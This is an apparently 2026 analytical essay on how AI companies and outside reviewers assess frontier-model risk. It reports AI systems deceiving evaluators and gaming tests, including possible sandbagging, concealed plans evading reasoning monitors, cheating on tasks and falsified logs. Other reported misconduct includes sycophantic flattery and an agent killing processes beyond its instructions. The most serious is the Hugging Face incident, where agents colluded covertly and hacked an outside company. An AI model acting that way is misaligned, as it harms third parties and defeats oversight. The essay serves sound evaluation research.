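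The teams also found hazards they couldn't fix, such as understaffing or computer systems that didn't work together. Some described these problems frankly, hoping that executives would act. But an observer at one meeting noted that staff didn't write down some of the changes they wanted because they were sure they could never make them. An AI engineer who expects the company to release a model whatever she finds might leave out a hazard for the same reason.

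Some executives said a safety case would make them prioritise a problem. Others worried that putting a hazard in writing would oblige the board to spend money on it while worse problems elsewhere went undocumented, or that the document would reach the press. One compared the situation to a council that pays for a road crossing only after somebody has died.

One team nevertheless told its board that its safety case showed the hospital's processes were unsafe. This may be the most encouraging result in the study, because the team didn't force the evidence to support a reassuring conclusion. AI companies could explicitly allow their safety case teams to report that they tried to argue that a system was safe and failed.

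An AI company has some advantages over these hospitals, including more engineers and more control over its own product. But Liberati and colleagues couldn't establish whether the safety cases made patients safer, partly because the data on care and its results were poor. No regulator reviewed the documents, so the study doesn't show how teams would behave if they needed approval to continue.

### What gets lost between teams

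Older interview studies help explain why the relevant facts often don't reach the person writing the document. For *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (2021), Nahar, Lewis and colleagues interviewed 45 people, mostly data scientists or software engineers, at 28 organisations that were building products with machine learning. They sent the participants a draft, and the ten who replied broadly agreed with it.

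Some misunderstandings came from ordinary words. A data scientist might use "performance" to mean how often a model is right, while a software engineer takes it to mean how fast the model responds. Other problems arose when people made promises without asking the specialists. One participant described a project manager who wanted to claim that a product had no false positives (false alarms), which the participant knew at once wouldn't work. This is the same kind of mistake as the policy analyst's "cannot", and here someone who understood the model objected.

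Nahar and colleagues also found gaps in testing that better wording couldn't fix. The people who built a model often checked its accuracy and considered the rest of the product someone else's job. In several organisations, the product team didn't plan to test the whole product either. Similarly, an AI developer could have one team test a model with the filters off and another test the filters, while nobody checks whether an attacker can get past both. Only 11 of the 28 organisations collected data on how their product behaved in use, so most had no systematic way to discover that an earlier judgement was wrong.

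The two organisations that developed the model and the product in parallel reported fewer problems with requirements, because their data scientists could reject unrealistic requirements early. This supports bringing specialists in sooner, but the evidence is self-reported and comes from only two organisations.

Most of the people Wu and colleagues interviewed for their more recent study also complained about handovers, so the problem seems to persist. Their study adds evidence that structured questions can help. Neither study provides much evidence about lawyers. In the 2021 interviews, participants mentioned working with legal experts far less often than the other problems, and Wu and colleagues didn't recruit any legal experts.

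### Extra work with little authority

Someone usually has to do extra work to bring the groups together. Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry Practice*, studied how people at technology companies try to stop AI products from treating some groups of people unfairly. The 23 practitioners they spoke to, from 17 companies, included data scientists, designers, engineers and product managers. Seventeen were interviewed and twelve took part in workshops, with six doing both.

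Deng and colleagues describe teams that held joint meetings where engineers explained a model's error rates and colleagues who dealt with customers explained which errors would hurt people. A data scientist worked with user researchers on a glossary that explained mathematical definitions of fairness with healthcare examples. A designer said that after similar meetings her colleagues began to use the same terms and understand each other's goals. These accounts are good evidence that cooperation became easier, but the study didn't test whether the products became fairer.

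Participants also attached their work to procedures the company already took seriously. One data scientist's team had repeatedly failed to get the company to adopt a fairness checklist. The team then added fairness questions to a privacy form that every team had to complete before a launch, which got people to answer them. The data scientist still wanted a separate fairness review eventually, partly because privacy and fairness can conflict. A company that added questions about severe risks to an existing legal form might also get more answers but still not ask the right questions.

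Numbers were another way to get attention. One product manager scored teams from 1 to 10 because engineers don't like low scores. Another found that a numerical measure of unfairness made it much easier to talk to data scientists, but said it lost "a lot of nuances". The 4.9% upper bound in the network example could lose nuance too, because an executive may remember the figure and forget that it applies only to one set of tools, with the filters off, and only if the quiz measured the right thing.

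Most companies' annual evaluations didn't count the work of connecting engineers, policy staff and lawyers. One engineer wrote training material in her spare time, and her company used it to help introduce new employees to the subject. Colleagues also expected a single workshop to settle questions that needed regular discussion. A company that wants someone to do this work should include it in the person's job and allow time for it.

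*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali and colleagues, 2023), a qualitative study of AI ethics workers, found that their companies had published ethics policies but often didn't carry them out. The workers had little formal authority and had to persuade product teams that were under pressure to meet performance targets. Those who pushed for changes often took a high personal risk, which could be especially acute for people from marginalised groups.

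This affects what an assessment contains, because an employee who can only persuade must choose which objections to raise. She may object to a missing test but not to a misleading word. Ali and colleagues studied ethics workers rather than people who assess severe risks, and the largest developers now have written procedures for raising concerns. But the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 say that people can still lose their jobs over such work, which OpenAI disputes.

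More recent evidence about the extra work comes from online safety, a neighbouring field. In *Bridging Boundaries*, Menking, Elswah and colleagues (2025) describe their own research with partners from universities, companies, governments and non-profits. They too found that coordination was essential and often invisible, and that the partners had different incentives and deadlines. Their practical advice is based on experience, and they didn't test whether following it produces better research.

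### A team that changed its question

Moats, Holtrop and colleagues (2025) argue in *Making problems* that disagreements can be useful because they lead a team to ask a better question. Their evidence is a project they began in 2020 to map research on AI ethics. The group included specialists in sociology, anthropology, philosophy and the statistical study of science. At the end, each member listed the project's turning points, and the group traced four of them to disagreements between their ways of working.

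Moats had assumed that research across disciplines meant people from different fields working together. His colleagues pointed out that a computer scientist working alone might also think about ethics, so the group broadened its question to cover different ways that disciplines can meet. They then disagreed about which papers to include, and the choice of search method changed the evidence they had to explain. A simple search for "artificial intelligence" and words beginning with "ethic" found 1,287 papers, while a method that scored papers on a longer list of terms found 5,455.

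The third disagreement began when Moats said he couldn't make a map that "works" from the papers. When a colleague asked what he meant, it emerged that Moats expected a good map to show opposing camps, as his earlier maps of social media arguments had. An anthropologist who would not normally have attended such a technical meeting helped bring out this assumption. The group decided to use the maps to start discussions instead of treating them as a true picture of the field.

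One research team showed its maps to two focus groups of five to seven people. The participants mostly criticised the maps for leaving out their disciplines or favourite papers, and they disagreed about whether a team should define its terms before it starts. The same kind of map had produced useful discussion inside the research team, whose members had more time and trusted each other. A company that shows its engineers and lawyers the same chart may therefore not get a productive conversation.

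Moats and colleagues make a convincing case that cooperation changed what they were looking for. They are less able to show that it improved the answer, because they were judging their own project from memory. They had no firm deadline and described the work as a "passion project". The managers of the French expert panels also encouraged scientists to disagree openly, but they had to deliver a report to a public authority.

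A policy lead could usefully change the question while the engineers were still planning the network test. She might point out that the small safety case omits the hazard of a model that only helps a skilled criminal work faster, and the engineers could then design a second test. If she raised this only after seeing the results, the team would have to be more careful, because a company whose model had succeeded twice in 60 attempts could decide that the real question was whether the model succeeds reliably, and truthfully answer no. The team should therefore publish its original question and the answer, even if it has since thought of a better question.

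## What outside reviewers found, and how much access they needed

Studies of mixed teams seldom test whether a team reached the right answer. Outside reviewers come closer to doing so because they compare a finished assessment with other evidence, and some have seen private drafts, training records and internal test scores. In four reviews from 2025 and 2026, the reviewers' access ranged from little more than published papers to eleven weeks at Anthropic.

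| What the reviewers examined | People and time | Evidence beyond the published text | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Six people, about four months of full-time work in total | A clarification of the main claim | A chance to comment on a draft |
| Anthropic's sabotage reports on Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 | A small METR team, about ten weeks and then three | Uncut reports, internal reviews, answers to questions | Review before publication; for Opus 4.6, also a veto |
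| AI agents used inside four companies | METR, with a one-month assessment window | Internal models and private information about their use | Approval of private facts; a right to leave silently |
| The pace of research at Anthropic | METR staff equal to about 2.5 full-time people, eleven weeks | Scores for unreleased models, data on computing and staff, about 15 interviews | Redaction of anything not already public; no veto |

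### Six people and a published argument

In May 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming against its developer. Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, set out to show that the model was not safe to deploy, the approach Leveson recommends for reviewers.

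Google DeepMind's argument has two branches:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans. It would also need situational awareness, meaning a working knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether anyone is watching it.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

If both statements are true, the conclusion follows. The second branch has some margin for error because Gemini did badly on both sets of tests. If the model had both abilities, each set must have missed one, which would be unlikely if the sets had unrelated weaknesses. But a model that failed on purpose would fail both sets, and Barrett and colleagues found no proof that Gemini hadn't done this.

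The reviewers also found that the safety case didn't define "severe harm". In another paper, Google DeepMind had understandably left the exact threshold to society. But nobody can check a claim about avoiding severe harm without knowing what would count, so the reviewers had to write their own definition, drawing on New York's RAISE Act and a scale from a British security agency. They set the threshold at more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

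Google DeepMind supported the first branch mainly by comparing the model with its own employees. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. Barrett and colleagues responded by citing two accidents. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

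Neither accident required stealth. If a careless change can get past ordinary controls, a hostile one might too. Knight Capital's loss was less than half of what the reviewers counted as severe, so only CrowdStrike meets their standard, but one counterexample is enough to refute a claim that something can't happen. The accidents are weaker evidence against the claim about situational awareness, because to cause such an outage deliberately, a model would have to work out which of many possible changes would do it, and that takes some knowledge of where it is and what it can reach.

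For the second branch, the reviewers asked whether the test results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They found moderate support for the narrow claim that Gemini doesn't reliably show these abilities on Google DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks them in real use. The two claims differ in the same way as "It failed 60 of 60 attempts" and "The model cannot do this." Google DeepMind's wording varied similarly. In the abstract, it called the model "almost certainly incapable" of such harm, but the main claim in the argument diagram was that the model "could not" cause it.

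Between them, the six reviewers had experience of safety assurance, AI governance, machine learning and model testing. All had scientific or technical backgrounds, and they don't mention a lawyer in the group. Some had never worked on a safety case before. Each read the case alone and wrote down doubts before the group discussed it. The pooled notes already contained many of the problems the group later worked out in detail, and the more experienced members had spotted more of them.

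Barrett and colleagues recommend this order to avoid groupthink. They also want reviewers to list the ways a system could cause harm before they look at the developer's list. A company could copy this with little effort by having an engineer, a policy lead and a lawyer each mark up a draft separately before the meeting, so that the two quieter ones don't adjust their views to match the first speaker's.

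The reviewers lost time because they lacked access. They couldn't tell whether anyone had used the safety case to decide on the model's release, so each guessed at its purpose, and together they came up with 14 possibilities. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within Google DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees. Someone at the company could have answered either question in a sentence. The reviewers write that with closer contact they might have sent the case back early and asked for the missing parts.

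This uncertainty also weakens some of their criticism, because they judged the case by the standard for a release decision, and Google DeepMind may have meant it as research. They acknowledge this and praise the company for setting out its argument more explicitly than most developers do.

### Questions that Anthropic had to look up

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) was the company's first risk report, and was presented as practice for duties that might later arise under its Responsible Scaling Policy. Four members of staff wrote it, and two colleagues from the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team wrote an internal review. It covers sabotage, meaning actions a misaligned model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might poison its successor's training data. The report rates this risk as very low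 but not negligible. It avoids the term "safety case" because it describes a level of risk rather than claiming to have met a target.

METR and the internal reviewers both accepted this judgement but doubted some of the reasons for it. The authors disagreed with some of these doubts and chose to publish without resolving every disagreement. Readers are probably better off with a report and two critical reviews than with a text negotiated until nobody objects.

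METR's most useful step was asking Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reproduces the list but not Anthropic's answers. Several items concern the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, which people and automated monitors read for signs of trouble. If training penalises a model for writing down a bad plan, the model may learn to carry out the plan without writing it down.

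Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the written reasoning. METR asked for details, and its question was specific enough that Anthropic had to check. Anthropic found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible and revised parts of the report. No outsider could have caught the mistake from the text, and the authors apparently hadn't caught it either. METR doesn't suggest that anyone had hidden it.

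The correction mattered to METR's main disagreement with the authors, who had argued that a model with a hidden plan would almost certainly have revealed it somewhere in its reasoning. METR thought a model could pursue a bad aim by something like instinct, without stating it, especially if training had discouraged the model from stating such aims. METR still considered this unlikely in a model as limited as Opus 4.

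METR also tried to check Anthropic's answers against what employees believed. It asked to interview people who hadn't seen the answers, and Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers. This was a clever design because an engineer who didn't know that the official answer left out two partial successes might well mention them. But METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published. That person's account was broadly consistent with Anthropic's, which is mildly reassuring at best.

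### Zero out of sixteen

Anthropic published its next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the risk was very low but not negligible and finds the evidence weaker than the conclusion. METR thought that the model might recognise many of the tests as tests, and that Anthropic had done little to establish an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. METR's confidence was based partly on evidence from outside the report. It wrote that it would have been less confident if customers hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

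Anthropic's main evidence for an upper limit was a small staff survey. The company reported that none of the 16 participants believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. METR compared this with the system card, in which Anthropic had said that three participants originally thought such a replacement likely and two thought it already possible. All five changed their answers after a follow-up.

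METR couldn't tell whether the follow-up cleared up a misunderstanding about the question or put pressure on the five. Either way, the difference between the original and revised results is large. If the 16 were a random sample of staff, a result of zero would mean, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 17% of staff believe this. The original answers put the share at 31%. "0 of 16" was literally true but left out what a reader most needed to know, as did "We found no evidence that it can". METR noticed the omission without private access because both documents were public.

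Other findings did depend on private answers from Anthropic. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing a suspicious side task without attracting attention. It then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than the published result indicated. METR became slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had problems nobody had found.

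While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR also found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. METR warns that it didn't check the two models in the same way, but it reasonably asked what else Anthropic's assessment might have missed if it hadn't caught this sort of behaviour. METR recorded its view as "uncertain" on the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad aims from such an assessment.

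Anthropic revised both sabotage reports while METR was reviewing them. During the pilot, METR's list of issues fell from 6 significant and 17 minor to 3 significant and 9 minor. The revisions presumably improved the published report, but they also meant that METR was judging a text it had helped to improve. For Opus 4.6, METR addressed this by publishing a review of each version. METR (2026) advises readers to use its review of the February draft, Anthropic's original version. That review lists two significant and six minor issues that METR dropped after the revision. One was that Anthropic should state which abilities a model would need for sabotage, in a form that a test could refute.

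### What a count of redactions misses

METR judged Anthropic's redactions by four criteria: how much the company had cut, whether its stated reasons were right, whether it had fairly balanced its own interests against the public's, and whether the missing text mattered to METR's disagreements. In the pilot, Anthropic had removed details of how it filters data, trains models and runs its internal research. METR thought the cuts were justified, but asked Anthropic to summarise some of the removed material about differences between models. Anthropic added a short description.

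Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred. METR had both the redacted and unredacted versions, so it could assure readers that nothing else was missing. That assurance may be the most valuable thing a reviewer with private access can offer on redaction, because readers who trust the marks know which conclusions to treat with caution.

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic cut five passages and gave intellectual property as the reason for four of them. METR pointed out that one of the four contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive. METR agreed that publishing the passages would have done Anthropic some harm and given readers little information. METR also reworded one minor point in its own review to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review but didn't.

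The count of five redactions covers only text that was originally in the report. It excludes Anthropic's private answers to more than two dozen questions, which were never in the report. METR didn't review whether the facts in those answers belonged in the public version.

The problem was larger in the risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026. For the section on automated AI research, Anthropic didn't ask METR to comment on any particular redactions. But METR notes that the section relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that Anthropic only summarised. A company can therefore withhold important information from readers without redacting anything. METR could still tell that the survey was weak. In May it told readers that the results were weak evidence about the overall risk because, among other problems, the sample was too small and the questions were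 too coarse.

### A reviewer who hopes to come back

In February 2026 METR began a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to find out whether AI agents working inside these companies could set themselves up to run without anyone's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their full written reasoning, along with private information about what the models could do and how staff used and monitored them.

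METR wrote a private report for each of four companies. The companies approved which private facts METR could disclose, and METR then wrote a public report covering all four. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that the companies had no right to approve this public report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made small corrections in response.

No company could stop the public report, but until a company approved the use of its private information, it could leave the pilot without METR telling anyone. A company that disliked its private report could therefore have kept itself out of the public one. All four companies stayed, but readers can't know whether a fifth took part and left.

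The companies could also remove or anonymise any private information about themselves. METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the missing fact highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledges that companies removed some interesting supporting details without any note. Readers therefore knew less about what was missing than readers of Anthropic's sabotage reports, where the company marked each cut.

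METR's work depends on good relationships with the companies, and it says this shaped both the rules and the smaller decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it didn't push back on many redactions. It tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that had little bearing on the main question.

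One concern is that METR may have held unflattering claims to a higher standard than flattering ones. Leaving out a weak, marginal claim is good editing, but a double standard would gradually bias the report even if every sentence were true. METR stands by its conclusions and wants future assessments to have clearer rules about what companies must disclose. An evaluator that needs to be invited back can't easily impose such rules alone.

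### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The study took the equivalent of a little over six months of full-time staff work, compared with about four months for the review of Google DeepMind's safety case. The two reviews differed mainly in what people were willing to show the reviewers.

METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 times or near 3 times the earlier rate.

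The main published evidence is an index that combines models' scores on many tests. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

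Access made a clear difference to this estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that, from released models alone, one could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. That explanation no longer fits once the unreleased models are included. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration. If so, they changed their minds because of the evidence, as good reviewers should.

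METR had more access at Anthropic than in the four-company pilot in one respect, but not in every respect. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. In the pilot, METR could run the companies' internal models itself. At Anthropic it relied on company records and what staff told it, though records were arguably more useful than running models for the question it was studying.

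METR stated its result carefully, but an Associated Press story simplified it. The story, carried as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), opened by reporting that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. That sentence omitted both the "well-specified tasks" and the range from 1.3 to 3. A reporter has to fit a finding into one line, much as the policy analyst did with the network test.

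### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's time at Anthropic also let it compare the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how they differed. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

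METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's policy had used a doubling in the pace of AI progress as a threshold. Its public sentence put the company firmly below that threshold, though its own staff thought it could plausibly be above it. Anthropic can fairly reply that the sentence was probably true, since its best estimate was 1.97 and it suspected that figure was too high. But an estimate so close to two, with wide uncertainty, can't show which side of the threshold the company was on.

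Unlike in most disputes over redaction, it is hard to see what secret the missing sentence would have revealed. A competitor would learn almost nothing more from "we may have passed two" than from "not yet two". Anthropic could have published its doubt while keeping every supporting figure private.

Nothing public shows who chose the shorter wording. An engineer might have rounded off the result, a policy lead might have wanted a clear answer for the threshold, or a lawyer might have preferred a sentence with fewer admissions. The simpler version is the one that spread. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) told investors on 14 August that the company did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast. METR's account of the private version did not appear until 5 November, almost twelve weeks later.

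That day, METR also gave its verdict on the whole section in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra, speaking for herself, went further. Mowshowitz quotes her as concluding from METR's report and Anthropic's policy that the company seemed to have crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

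### The more a reviewer saw, the less a reader could check

Some of the best findings in these four reviews required no special access. Anyone with time, relevant experience and a reason to object could have asked what "severe harm" meant, remembered the CrowdStrike outage, or compared the "0 of 16" with the system card. A company could quickly get this kind of criticism of its own assessment by giving the finished draft to a few experienced people who had no part in writing it.

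METR found another kind of mistake through private access. Without that access, it wouldn't have learned about the training pressure on Opus 4's reasoning, the faulty side-task experiments, or the private doubt about a factor of two. In each case, the published text was clear and contained no sign of a problem.

Even with this access, METR never rejected Anthropic's overall judgement of catastrophic risk in the sabotage reviews or in its November review, though it disputed the company's reasons and degree of confidence. Anthropic's judgement may have been right, or METR may have relied too heavily on the company's own account to see a serious error, because most of its private evidence came from Anthropic. During the pilot, for example, METR couldn't directly verify the company's estimates of how much more computing had effectively gone into its newer models.

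Testing a safeguard directly avoids some of this. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. Even an honest description of the monitor would probably not have included weaknesses its builders hadn't discovered.

Readers also need to notice which parts of a document a reviewer covered. METR reviewed two sections of the August risk report, on misaligned models and on automated research. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) argues that the most serious disclosure was in another section, on chemical and biological weapons. Someone who heard only that METR had reviewed the report might assume METR had checked that section too.

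The hardest problem is that readers were least able to check the review that drew on the most access. Anyone who doubts Barrett and colleagues can download Google DeepMind's paper and check the argument themselves. Because of Anthropic's redactions, nobody outside the company and METR can do that with the November estimate. Even full publication might not have settled the matter. METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together.

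That uncertainty is a good reason to give a second evaluator the same uncut material. The evaluator could make its own estimate before seeing METR's, just as the six reviewers of the Google DeepMind case wrote their notes before seeing one another's. It could then publish only its estimate, the range, and the main reasons for any difference from METR's. Anthropic would have to trust a few more people with its secrets, but readers would learn whether two teams with the same evidence agree.

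## Where assessments and later events disagreed

Two evaluators with the same evidence can agree and both be wrong, so a model's behavior after the assessment is a better check. OpenAI has published long accounts of two episodes in which it missed something. Such an error can be a failure of teamwork, in which somebody at the company had the important information but it didn't reach or persuade whoever made the decision. It can also be a failure of measurement, in which nobody had the information because no test had produced it.

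### An update that users liked

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this version passed the company's checks.

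OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as a reward in training. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's automated tests mostly looked good, and a small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Staff who specialise in model behaviour also talked with it. Some said that it "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy. Some of its researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work wasn't yet part of that process.

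OpenAI trusted the good numbers over the testers' unease and launched the new version. It later described this as "the wrong call". The rollout finished on a Friday, and by Sunday OpenAI could see the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

The user trial was a weaker measure than it appeared because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up ratings, and it had just trained the model on the same kind of rating. A model that had learned to flatter users would do well in both training and the trial. The researchers who studied emotional reliance might have noticed this overlap if someone had asked them to review the launch plan.

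OpenAI's response to the testers was a failure of teamwork, though a less obvious one than it now seems. Suppose one update in 20 is harmful, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of harmful updates and 20% of harmless ones. Only about 17% of the updates that worry them will be harmful, so a company that always acted on their unease would hold back nearly five harmless updates for each harmful one. The real figures aren't public. But a few days' delay does little harm, and OpenAI could have used the time to ask the testers exactly what felt wrong and write a test for it.

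Afterwards, OpenAI promised to let problems such as deception or a bad personality block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the user trials looked good. It also added sycophancy tests and planned an optional early trial for some releases.

A similar conflict arose with a release in August 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that an updated model did worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm. About 90% of its responses followed OpenAI's policy, down from 97%. Trials with real users showed no increase in bad responses, so OpenAI released the model and said it would investigate the disparity. That may have been reasonable, because the trials looked for bad responses and not just for approval, and the simulated users were deliberately difficult. OpenAI still trusted evidence from users over a warning from another source, but this time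 it disclosed the conflict on the day of release.

### What OpenAI had written about GPT-5.6

The second episode began in OpenAI's own tests. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card*, published on 9 July 2026, OpenAI rated Sol, the most capable of three new models, High for hacking ability, one level below Critical. It wrote that in tests, Sol and a smaller model "were unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets". This careful wording is closer to the engineers' "It failed 60 of 60 attempts" than to the policy analyst's "cannot".

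In a separate part of the card, OpenAI reported that Sol went beyond what users wanted more often than its predecessor did, though still rarely. In one case it killed running processes and removed working copies of code on three virtual machines that the user hadn't named. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had found that Sol tried to cheat in 12% of samples from its hacking tests. In one task with no solution, Sol ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert at the institute.

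Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents in OpenAI's hacking tests broke into Hugging Face. About 95% of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and about 5% ran on Sol. OpenAI had no plans to release the internal model, and OpenAI's card covered only Sol and the two smaller models. European reporting rules may not apply to the internal model either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

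The incident therefore doesn't clearly refute the sentence about Sol, but it does show how little readers could learn from that sentence about the models OpenAI was running. OpenAI kept Sol's High rating in August. Late that month, the web version of its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) still had the sentence unchanged, although OpenAI had added a passage on another subject. A note explaining why the incident hadn't changed the claim would have been useful.

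The card also reported separate tests for whether Sol could carry out an attack and whether it would overstep its instructions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did both. If the people behind the two sets of tests had written a scenario together, they might have asked what a persistent model would do when its hacking task had no solution, which the British institute had already seen on a small scale.

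METR had reviewed Sol before its general release. In a post on 26 June, METR (2026) reported that Sol cheated at a higher rate than any public model it had tested in the same way. METR also estimated the length of task that Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR trusted neither figure.

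METR found it "reassuring" that OpenAI had detected and reported so much misbehaviour, because this suggested that the company would also detect something worse. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post, though METR says it did not change its conclusions for them. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, written before the model's general release, was more sceptical.

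Later events partly support METR. People at OpenAI noticed warning signs three times before the break-in but didn't respond strongly enough. METR had tested Sol through an interface, and Charnock and colleagues use the incident to illustrate how little such testing can establish about a company's internal safeguards.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI invited two people from METR and one from Redwood Research to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in six days on site. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, and their written reasoning shows that they recognised it was outside their task.

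The design of the test contributed to the incident. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and agents given an impossible task tended to look for ways to cheat. In its technical report, OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

Wijk and colleagues published on the same day as OpenAI, and the two accounts differ in two places. OpenAI describes the agents as trying to steal solutions, while Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI also wrote that none of the attempts it saw to falsify records had affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues, however, found small falsified passages in about 7% of the records OpenAI gave them. Both statements can be true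 only if the graders and monitors used different records from the ones Wijk and colleagues received. Wijk and colleagues hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication, so neither document resolves the difference.

The investigators acknowledge several limits to their work. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 records, chosen by searching for signs of intrusion. It later invited them back twice and supplied almost 1,200 records chosen by a broader search, which led them to revise their report substantially. They couldn't run the internal model that did most of the damage. They had far too much material to read, so they used Sol to analyse it, although Sol had taken part in the attack. They found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

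Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked for a review of only the events between 7 and 13 July. The agreed scope also excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether the safeguards worked and how well OpenAI had responded. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants full investigations to cover the causes in training and accepts that this could take weeks or months.

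### Who knew what before the break-in

Because of those exclusions, the public evidence about teamwork comes almost entirely from OpenAI itself.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Did not end the activity, which continued into June |
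| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service | Rebuilt the service; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19–20 July | Responders investigated a new alert and connected it with the break-in that Hugging Face had announced on 16 July | Stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

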